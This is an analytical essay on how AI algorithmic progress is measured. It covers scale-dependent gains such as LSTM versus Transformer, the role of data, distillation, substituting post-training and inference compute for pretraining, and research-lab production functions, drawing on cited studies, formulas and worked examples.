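Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer, and developers had quadrupled training compute every year. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM would still have risen by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, each year. An analyst who compared each year's model with an LSTM would have reported steady algorithmic progress for as long as compute kept growing, even though the algorithm never changed.

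The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent each year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

The A × C formula has a serious problem because it describes a set of methods by one number, A, even though their advantage can depend on scale. An LSTM needs 6 times the compute to match a Transformer at one scale and thousands of times at another. Some of the measured growth in A therefore comes from using more compute, and a developer with no additional compute would not have gained it.

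The research organisation Forethought used figures from the first version of the paper to show how large this part could be. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares a 21,400-fold gain along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which a developer can do only once.

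Forethought also suspects that the paper understates how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2-fold, but *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates 7-fold at 10^22 operations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20-fold at 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but at different rates.

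### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments end about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the first version extrapolates them, so a small error in the slopes greatly changes the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent narrower or wider, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Because this range is so wide, the rough agreement with Ho's 22,000-fold estimate only weakly supports either figure.

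The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several designs for translation, including a hybrid of Transformer and LSTM.

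Another objection is that the team tested too few innovations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which draws heavily on the paper, Steven Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a 10-fold gain. One reader replied with a long list of methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments omit, including Muon, a newer optimiser that the reader credits with a gain of about 2-fold. A member of the Gundlach team answered that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, to match Ho's estimate. This answers the criticism of the paper but doesn't show how much the newer methods' gains depend on scale.

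It is also unclear how much scale dependence distorted Ho's estimate. Byrnes thinks the reported 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of comparing ever-larger Transformers with old LSTMs. Another reader pointed out that Ho's data include many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. In principle, a regression can use this variation to separate the effects of compute and time, though only imprecisely.

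Finally, loss was the only output that the experiments measured. They therefore miss reinforcement learning and methods that let models handle long documents.

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Different architectures can have different scaling slopes, and even a modest difference produces a large factor over many orders of magnitude. Whether the factor at the frontier is 500 or 30,000 is still unknown.

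### Comparing each model with the last

Davidson agrees that scale dependence inflates measured gains but argues that the inflation is small if AI companies compare each new model with the previous one. Last year's methods already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison. Only the newest methods can bias the measurement, and only over the growth in compute between the two models.

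In his invented example of a 3.3-fold gain, the company also tripled its training compute between its 2025 and 2026 models. To remove that effect, it should:

1. Train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations.
2. Use the scaling curve of the 2025 methods to find how much compute they would need to match this smaller model. Suppose the answer is 2.5 × 10^25.
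3. Divide the second figure by the first. The gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

The company has therefore overstated the fixed-compute gain by a factor of 1.33.

The real bias depends on how quickly the new methods' gain grows with scale. If the gain grows with compute C as C^γ, tripling compute inflates it by a factor of 3^γ. The table shows the effect on the same 3.3-fold measurement.

| How the gain from new methods grows | Inflation when compute triples | Gain at fixed compute |
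|---|---|---|
| C^0.04, as from the 2017 Transformer design to the modern one | 1.05-fold | 3.2-fold |
| C^0.26, as in Davidson's example | 1.33-fold | 2.5-fold |
| C^0.39, as from LSTM to Transformer | 1.53-fold | 2.2-fold |

Even if a company made a change as important as the Transformer every year, two-thirds of the measured factor would remain. This supports Davidson's conclusion if companies measure progress the way he guesses they do. If they instead used a five-year-old baseline, with compute tripling each year, an exponent of 0.26 would inflate the gain about 4-fold. His defence also doesn't apply to outsiders' estimates that fit one trend to many years of models.

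Davidson's adjustment also assumes that researchers would have found the same new methods with a fixed supply of chips. They might not have if they needed ever-larger training runs to notice that a method worked.

Davidson wants companies to publish the results of these fixed-compute comparisons. The results would help show what algorithmic gains consist of, and would also help in judging whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty about that question.

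### The case for data

Scale dependence cannot easily explain why capabilities have kept improving in periods when training compute barely grew. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation. It credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. He holds that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data.

Millidge argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text, designed around the tasks they want models to perform. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending shows that companies consider data valuable, but it doesn't show how much training compute the data saves them.

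The results of Gundlach and colleagues seem at first to suggest that better data contributed little to the measured gains. Their revised total is only 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and data is just one of the omitted factors that could explain that gap. They also cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the study claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new dataset.

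But their experiments and Ho's estimate both measure loss on ordinary text. Byrnes points out that better training data does little to help a model predict a fixed body of text. Training on textbooks instead of forum posts may make a model much better at answering exam questions but worse at predicting forum posts. Data could therefore account for much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the progress in loss.

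#### Holding the data fixed

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), responds to Millidge's view with evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. The dataset is fixed and the model size nearly so, so any improvement must come from something other than the data or model size.

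He estimates that the compute needed for a model of this kind fell about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all the time saved during the competition came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster. The gains were about the same for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't appear to depend strongly on scale within that range.

The speedrun rate is almost identical to the 1.58-fold a year that the earlier paper implies for 10^18 operations, but Gundlach himself calls the match suspiciously close. The paper's rate covers a period that starts in 2012 and includes the switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the paper implies a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun trend implies 6.8-fold. The gap may exist because contestants found tricks that work only for this task, and the paper may also have missed some innovations.

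To estimate the effect of data, Gundlach used Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and compared his models with the originals on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. His version of the largest GPT-2 matched the original with under 30 billion tokens, while the original probably took about 100 billion. The smallest version needed under 10 billion, a reduction of about 10-fold. Including that reduction would raise the total gain since 2019 from 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

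Much of this saving may come from more efficient training rather than better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small dataset many times over, and probably with a poor balance between parameters and tokens. It could have avoided much of the waste by using more web pages of the same quality. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at 2-fold to 4-fold and concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it". He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics.

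#### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two explanations against each other. They chose a representative model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a collection of pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which is filtered with software trained to recognise useful text. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

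Newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. But the gains again overlap. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 brought a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

The result supports Millidge for small models and general benchmarks, but the balance could be different at the frontier. Many changes to model recipes keep very large training runs from failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without learning less from the best text. Strict filtering also leaves fewer unique tokens, so a large model has to train on them repeatedly. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data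 Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering would shrink with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. These tests consist mainly of questions in ordinary English, and models trained on the Pile, a later dataset with more scientific papers, code and legal texts, scored lower on them than models trained on the 2019 web pages. A coding benchmark might have ranked the two datasets differently.

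Published records of commercial models rarely allow such a clean comparison. One reader of Byrnes's essay notes that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute, even though it followed the older Kaplan advice. The reader takes this as evidence of a large gain missing from published lists of algorithms. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data included 4 million books, far more than the other models had, and that better data could explain the difference just as well.

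Byrnes also considers nanochat, a recent model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from more efficient software. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

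### Compute hidden in another model

Some apparent progress in data comes from compute that wasn't counted. Records of a distilled "student" model often leave out the compute used to train its larger "teacher", as with Minitron 4B. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with only 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

How much compute distillation saves depends on how many students share a teacher. The gain is 33-fold if an analyst counts only the student's training, but the student could not exist without the teacher. Training both takes 103 percent of BERT's compute, so a single student saves nothing. If ten developers each train a student from the same teacher, the average compute per student, including a tenth of the teacher's, is 13 percent of BERT's, and the gain is almost 8-fold.

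Synthetic data can hide even more. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens, then trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them:

- Writing the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations.
- Training the small model takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations.

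Most databases would list only the second figure. If the small model performs as well as one trained on ordinary text with 6 × 10^23 operations, anyone using those records would calculate a 10-fold algorithmic gain. But the developer used more compute than the ordinary method would have needed, even without counting the large model's training.

This accounting error cannot explain all the measured progress. Some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still find that efficiency improves several-fold a year.

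Not all synthetic data depends on a stronger teacher. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Generating the games took compute, but there was no better player to copy, so the improvement advanced the frontier.

### What a developer could use in place of a larger training run

If a developer expected to quadruple its pretraining compute next year but cannot get the chips, it needs methods or data that are four times as efficient *at its present scale* to make up the shortfall. It would have them in about seven months if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, or in about three years at the 1.6-fold annual rate from the speedrun.

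If past gains were mostly scale-dependent, the slower rate is the better guide to what algorithms alone can do. The developer keeps the Transformer's existing advantage, but that advantage stops growing, and refinements that help equally at every scale have been modest. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than forecasts based on a 3-fold annual gain suggest.

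Forethought also argues, in the other direction, that some methods may become useful only above a certain scale, just as the Transformer's full benefits appeared only in larger models. A developer stuck at 10^27 operations might find many such methods that nobody could have noticed at 10^20. If so, the gains available in small models would not limit what researchers could still discover with a large but fixed stock of chips.

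Better data is a more direct replacement, because a developer can improve its text without enlarging the training run. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and repeated selection from a fixed archive eventually stops producing gains. Further progress would have to come from expert writing, new sources or synthetic text, none of which their experiment covers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow very rapid AI progress but probably not stop it.

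Distillation lets the developer with the strongest model make cheaper copies of it, but it doesn't replace the larger pretraining run that would produce a better teacher.

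## Post-training and inference compute in place of pretraining

A developer that cannot get the chips for a larger pretraining run can instead train its existing model further or let it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have done both since 2024, and scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly. But the gain from one round of extra post-training is not enough to predict how much the next round would add to the same pretrained model.

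### The compute-equivalent gain of a post-training method

Researchers usually convert the benefit of a post-training method into pretraining compute:

1. They collect scores and training compute for several models from one family that do not use the method.
2. They fit a curve of score against compute.
3. They find the compute at which this curve reaches the score of the model that does use the method.
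4. They divide that figure by the compute that went into the base model.

Suppose a base model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations scores 50 percent on an exam, and that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute within its model family raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.2. After post-training, the model scores 76 percent, so its log-odds have risen from 0 to ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15. Achieving the same score through pretraining alone would take 10^(1.15/1.2), or about 9, times the compute.

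The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.79 on a different exam, and with that slope the same two scores would give a 29-fold gain.

In an early survey, Davidson and colleagues (2023) examined gains from methods applied after pretraining, such as better prompts and access to tools. A single method usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would, according to a table in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. These estimates are rough, and each covers one method in isolation.

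Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the method to early reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and compared GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and of the same order on tests of competition mathematics. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their base models.

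The estimate has several weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed which base model each reasoning model came from. The larger GPT models tended to come later and use better algorithms, so the curve overstates the effect of compute, which makes the gain from reasoning look too small. And there may not be enough text for the larger pretraining run in the comparison.

The gain also varies between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed the most reasoning, gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About 10 percent of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. One of these was GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with short answers that software can check. Most benchmarks consist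 of such tasks, so they probably overstate the average gain across all work.

Some published gains also come partly from measurement error. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several widely cited improvements shrank or disappeared when the trained model and its baseline had the same budget, prompts and dataset version.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. The objection is fair where no amount of pretraining would produce the same score. The fitted curve still gives a compute equivalent for such a score, because it is shaped so that enough compute always leads to a perfect score. The conversion is more meaningful on tests where small post-trained models match large base models.

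### Why one gain cannot reveal the elasticity

A compute-equivalent gain is the extra pretraining that would have improved performance as much as a particular amount of post-training did. Each gain gives only one point on an isoquant, so estimating σ takes more than one such comparison.

Suppose a developer increases post-training compute 100-fold from a very low level, and this improves performance as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute would. CES functions with very different elasticities can reproduce this result if they give pretraining different weights, but their predictions for another 100-fold increase in post-training compute differ sharply.

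| σ | Weight on pretraining | Gain from 100 times the post-training | Gain from 10,000 times the post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 10-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 | 0.67 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 0.81 | 10-fold | 610-fold |

At σ = 0.5, the first increase gives almost all the benefit that post-training can ever provide, while at σ = 2 most of the benefit comes from later increases. Ho and Berg's 10-fold gain is consistent with both values.

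Reinforcement learning also started with very little compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would add about a third to total training compute. A second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5. A developer short of chips could manage the first increase much more easily than the second.

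### How far reinforcement learning can take one pretrained model

Khatri and colleagues measured how the returns to reinforcement learning change as one model receives more of it. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, and tested the models on mathematics problems held out from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

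R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply R rises. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

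B was about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, a model reaches 80 percent of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94 percent at four times and 99 percent at ten times. The ceiling, which resembles the data floor in pretraining, was a success rate of about 61 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Better methods can raise the ceiling. With a less refined recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, although learning was slower at first. These changes are to the algorithm or to inference compute, so they shift the curve rather than move the developer along it.

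A larger pretrained model also had a much higher performance ceiling. It exceeded the best performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This is another single point on an isoquant, and the comparison excludes the larger model's extra pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues left a scaling law covering both pretraining and reinforcement learning to future work.

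### Experiments that vary both stages

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted such a law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can learn it and software can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on analysis written out as possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

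The joint experiment consisted of 36 combinations. It covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with several amounts of pretraining for each and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed

R = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the loss after pretraining, and f(L) is the score the model would reach with 10^20 operations of reinforcement learning. C is the reinforcement-learning compute used, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in it. A lower pretraining loss raises f, and models pretrained on more tokens also have a higher g. Model size has a weaker effect on g.

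When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out all the runs with the largest model, the error rose to almost 5 points, so the law is much less reliable beyond the sizes they trained.

#### The elasticity implied by the chess law

According to the fitted law, a developer should devote about 20 percent of its compute to reinforcement learning when the best model size is 50 million parameters, and 28 percent when it is 680 million. The elasticity of substitution, σ, cannot be estimated from this rise, because an operation costs the same in either stage at every budget and so the relative price never changes. With a fixed relative price, the best split under a CES function would stay the same as the budget grew.

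Shen and colleagues do not report an elasticity, but their law implies one. For a model of fixed size at the best split,

1/σ = 1 + s · (2a + b)

where

- s is reinforcement learning's share of total compute
- a is the percentage rise in g when pretraining compute rises by 1 percent
- b is the percentage by which the benefit of further pretraining shrinks when pretraining compute rises by 1 percent

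If a and b were both zero, the law would be a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1. In the chess experiments, a is positive. For reasonably well-trained models, b is between 0 and about 0.7, based on the fitted exponents. The gain g rises by about 0.017 for each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens. Assuming g is between 0.02 and 0.07, a is between 0.1 and 0.4. With s between 0.2 and 0.28, these ranges give a σ between about 0.7 and 1.

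The two stages of training therefore look like mild complements in this experiment. But the law has no ceiling, because most of the runs were too short to reach one. Adding a ceiling like the one Khatri and colleagues found would lower σ for models already well past C_mid.

Chess is also much simpler than language. Its vocabulary has 81 tokens, and a model needs no knowledge of the world to play it. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. More pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. This supports the general pattern, but because they used only one model size, it doesn't show that the elasticity is the same.

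#### Whether larger models gain more

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with over 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure of loss was the share of test problems that the model got wrong, and it followed

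log(loss) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) is the rate at which reinforcement learning reduces its errors. This rate rises with model size towards a limit, K, and reaches half of that limit at size N₀. Above 32 billion parameters, k rose much less with size. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same total compute, because each of its training steps used less compute. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

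Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found no such benefit from size over a smaller range of model sizes. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining. On difficult mathematics problems, the larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve by more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its improvement much larger.

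The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so their experiment compares total gains, while Tan and colleagues estimate how fast errors fall as compute rises. The results also depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Raising accuracy from 10 to 20 percent adds as many percentage points as raising it from 50 to 60 percent, but only the first doubles the number of correct answers. This is why the σ for chess depends on b as well as a.

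In both Bansal's and Shen's results, the text a model has been trained on matters more for later learning than the model's size. A developer that cannot afford a larger pretraining run could therefore still improve the returns to reinforcement learning by changing its pretraining data.

*EvoLM* (2025) trained over 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters through every stage and found diminishing returns from both excessive pretraining and excessive post-training. Complements would produce this pattern, but inputs with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 can also have diminishing returns.

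*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) represents each training stage with a small linear network, simple enough to analyse mathematically. In this model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning did not always rise with the budget, whereas it did in the chess experiments. Limited pretraining data also set a minimum error that later training could not remove, and quadrupling the data roughly halved that minimum. Such a limit is likely in this model because it assumes that post-training cannot change the features learned in pretraining.

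Developers divide reinforcement-learning compute between generating attempts, grading them and updating the model. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, found that the best division changed with the model's size, the budget, the grader and the test. A poor division would make reinforcement learning look like a worse replacement for pretraining than it is.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

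Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, it can replace less pretraining, because developers will eventually need a better pretrained model.

The main evidence for this view comes from letting models try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025), as described by Shen and colleagues, found that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k is large.

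Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt per problem has risen from 5 to 60 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 96 percent of them, while the trained model would still solve only 60 percent.

However, Yuan and colleagues (2025), also cited by Shen's team, found that models can combine skills from pretraining into new ones during reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues describe a longer training run that led a small model to solution strategies its base model had not shown.

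Shen and colleagues could examine the question more directly because they could calculate the probability of every legal chess move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones. As a result, first-attempt scores rose steadily, while pass@16 barely changed for the larger models and sometimes fell. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did.

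How a model is trained before reinforcement learning may explain part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned some models on worked solutions, and in these models reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both scores. It raised pass@1 on simple mathematics problems from about 2 percent to 18 percent in a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, although some runs started this early did not improve.

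"New" is also a vague term when a model assigns some probability to almost every answer. If a base model finds a proof once in a billion attempts, it technically has the ability, but using it would take too much compute to be practical. For substitution, it matters more whether reinforcement learning or further pretraining can make that proof likely with less compute. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning was often the better use of compute for getting the first answer right, while pretraining was often better for getting at least one correct answer among many.

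### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use more compute on each answer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this trade-off for programs that play Hex, a board game. A program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth the compute per move.

This exchange rate held until the program was barely searching ahead and there was no more inference compute to remove. Within that range, a given percentage change in one input always offset the same percentage change in the other, so the isoquants have the Cobb-Douglas form, with σ = 1. This result comes from one game with exact rules and a clear winner.

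Snell and colleagues made the comparison for language models in 2024, using competition mathematics problems. On problems where a small model already had some success, extra inference compute let it outperform a model 14 times as large with the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and a larger pretrained model worked better.

"The same total cost" depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose a small model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, and the alternative is a model M times as large that trains on the same text and generates S tokens over its lifetime. If the small model generates k times as many tokens as the large one, then at 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated one, their costs are equal when

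6ND + 2NkS = M · (6ND + 2NS)

Solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) · D/S

For a model 14 times as large, the small model can afford the following amounts of extra inference:

| Tokens that the large model would generate | Tokens that the small model can generate for each of them |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the training tokens | 404 |
| As many as the training tokens | 53 |
| 10 times as many | 18 |
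| 100 times as many | 14 |

Extra inference compute is a cheap replacement for pretraining when a developer needs answers to only a few valuable questions, such as research problems. It is much less attractive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, because the developer pays the extra cost for every answer.

More recent models allow a rough estimate of how much inference compute it takes to replace pretraining compute. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, which separates part of the benefit of inference from that of training. Epoch AI finds that training and inference contributed about equally to the 10-fold gain, or about 3-fold each. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. At that rate, matching ten times the pretraining compute would take 100 to 400 times as many tokens, compared with 15 times the inference compute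 in Hex.

That calculation extends the trend well beyond the measured range. It also understates the role of inference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. The true rate could be quite different for another model or on another test.

Repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem, is another way to use inference compute. Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that when a model will be used this way, it can be best to train a smaller one on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

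Generating more attempts at a problem only helps if a person or program can pick out the right answer. Software can do this for code with good tests or proofs in a formal language. But no one can reliably judge which business strategy is best, and choosing the best of a thousand essays takes a lot of reading. Having the model reason for longer in a single attempt avoids this choice.

### The acceleration of 2024

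Progress across the field gives some indication of what these methods have achieved together. Epoch AI's estimate that the rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024 is based on the 17 models that set new highs on the Epoch Capabilities Index between late 2021 and late 2025. A line with one bend fits their scores better than a straight line, rising by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. The 90 percent confidence interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

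OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, a little after the end of the confidence interval for the date of the bend. This timing suggests that something else caused the acceleration, though the method may have placed the bend too early. Because the method requires the two parts of the line to meet, it would date the bend before the release of reasoning models if they brought both a sudden jump and a faster trend. At these slopes, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the bend back to April. The scores are too uncertain to settle this, since the interval for o1-preview alone runs from about 130 to 140.

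Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each predicted later models. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains unclear.

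The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely mainly on mathematics and programming, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

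Individual models show how large the effect could be. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, compared with 130 for the November version of GPT-4o. At the earlier pace of progress, that 12-point gain would have taken a year and a half. GPT-4.5, which relied on a much larger pretraining run, came out two months after o1 and scored 137.

Compute use is better documented for DeepSeek's models. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 used about 18 percent more training compute than V3, and its time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for V3. The confidence intervals overlap widely, though, and DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of this kind of post-training.

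None of these comparisons separates the effect of post-training from that of inference compute. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and higher inference budgets were all introduced within a few months, and the index records a model's score without adjusting for the number of tokens it used. The acceleration also cannot be used to estimate σ, because developers had previously used very little reinforcement learning, and adding a neglected input can bring large gains whether it is a complement or a substitute.

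OpenAI was able to advance the frontier for a while without a larger training run. GPT-5 scored 13 points more than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (September 2025) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, and predicts that GPT-6 will probably not repeat this.

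## Researchers and experiment compute

The second production function describes how researchers and experiment compute produce new algorithms. Researchers think of ideas and write code, then use the compute to test whether the ideas work. If the two inputs are gross complements, a lab that can't get more chips will soon gain little from extra researchers, whether human or AI.

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate this elasticity at frontier AI companies, and nobody appears to have published another estimate since. Their two estimates were 2.58, which would make the inputs strong substitutes, and −0.10, which would make them almost perfect complements.

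### Two models of a research lab

Whitfill and Wu split a lab's decisions into two steps. The lab first decides how much compute to use for training and serving users, and how much research effort it wants. It then picks the cheapest mix of researchers and experiment compute that provides this effort. Only the second step is needed to estimate σ. They also assume that AI did no research work before 2025, so labour is the number of human employees. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

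In the baseline model, research effort is a CES function of experiment compute, K, and human researchers, H. With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, minimising costs gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

This is the standard equation with no term for biased technical change. Regressing compute per worker on relative prices then gives σ as the slope.

In the second model, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E, instead of raw compute:

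E = x·K/C

C is the lab's training compute, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run is enough to predict the result, x is 1,000. The estimating equation follows in two steps:

1. One experiment costs rC/x, so minimising costs gives ln(E/H) = σ·ln(wx/(rC)) + constant.
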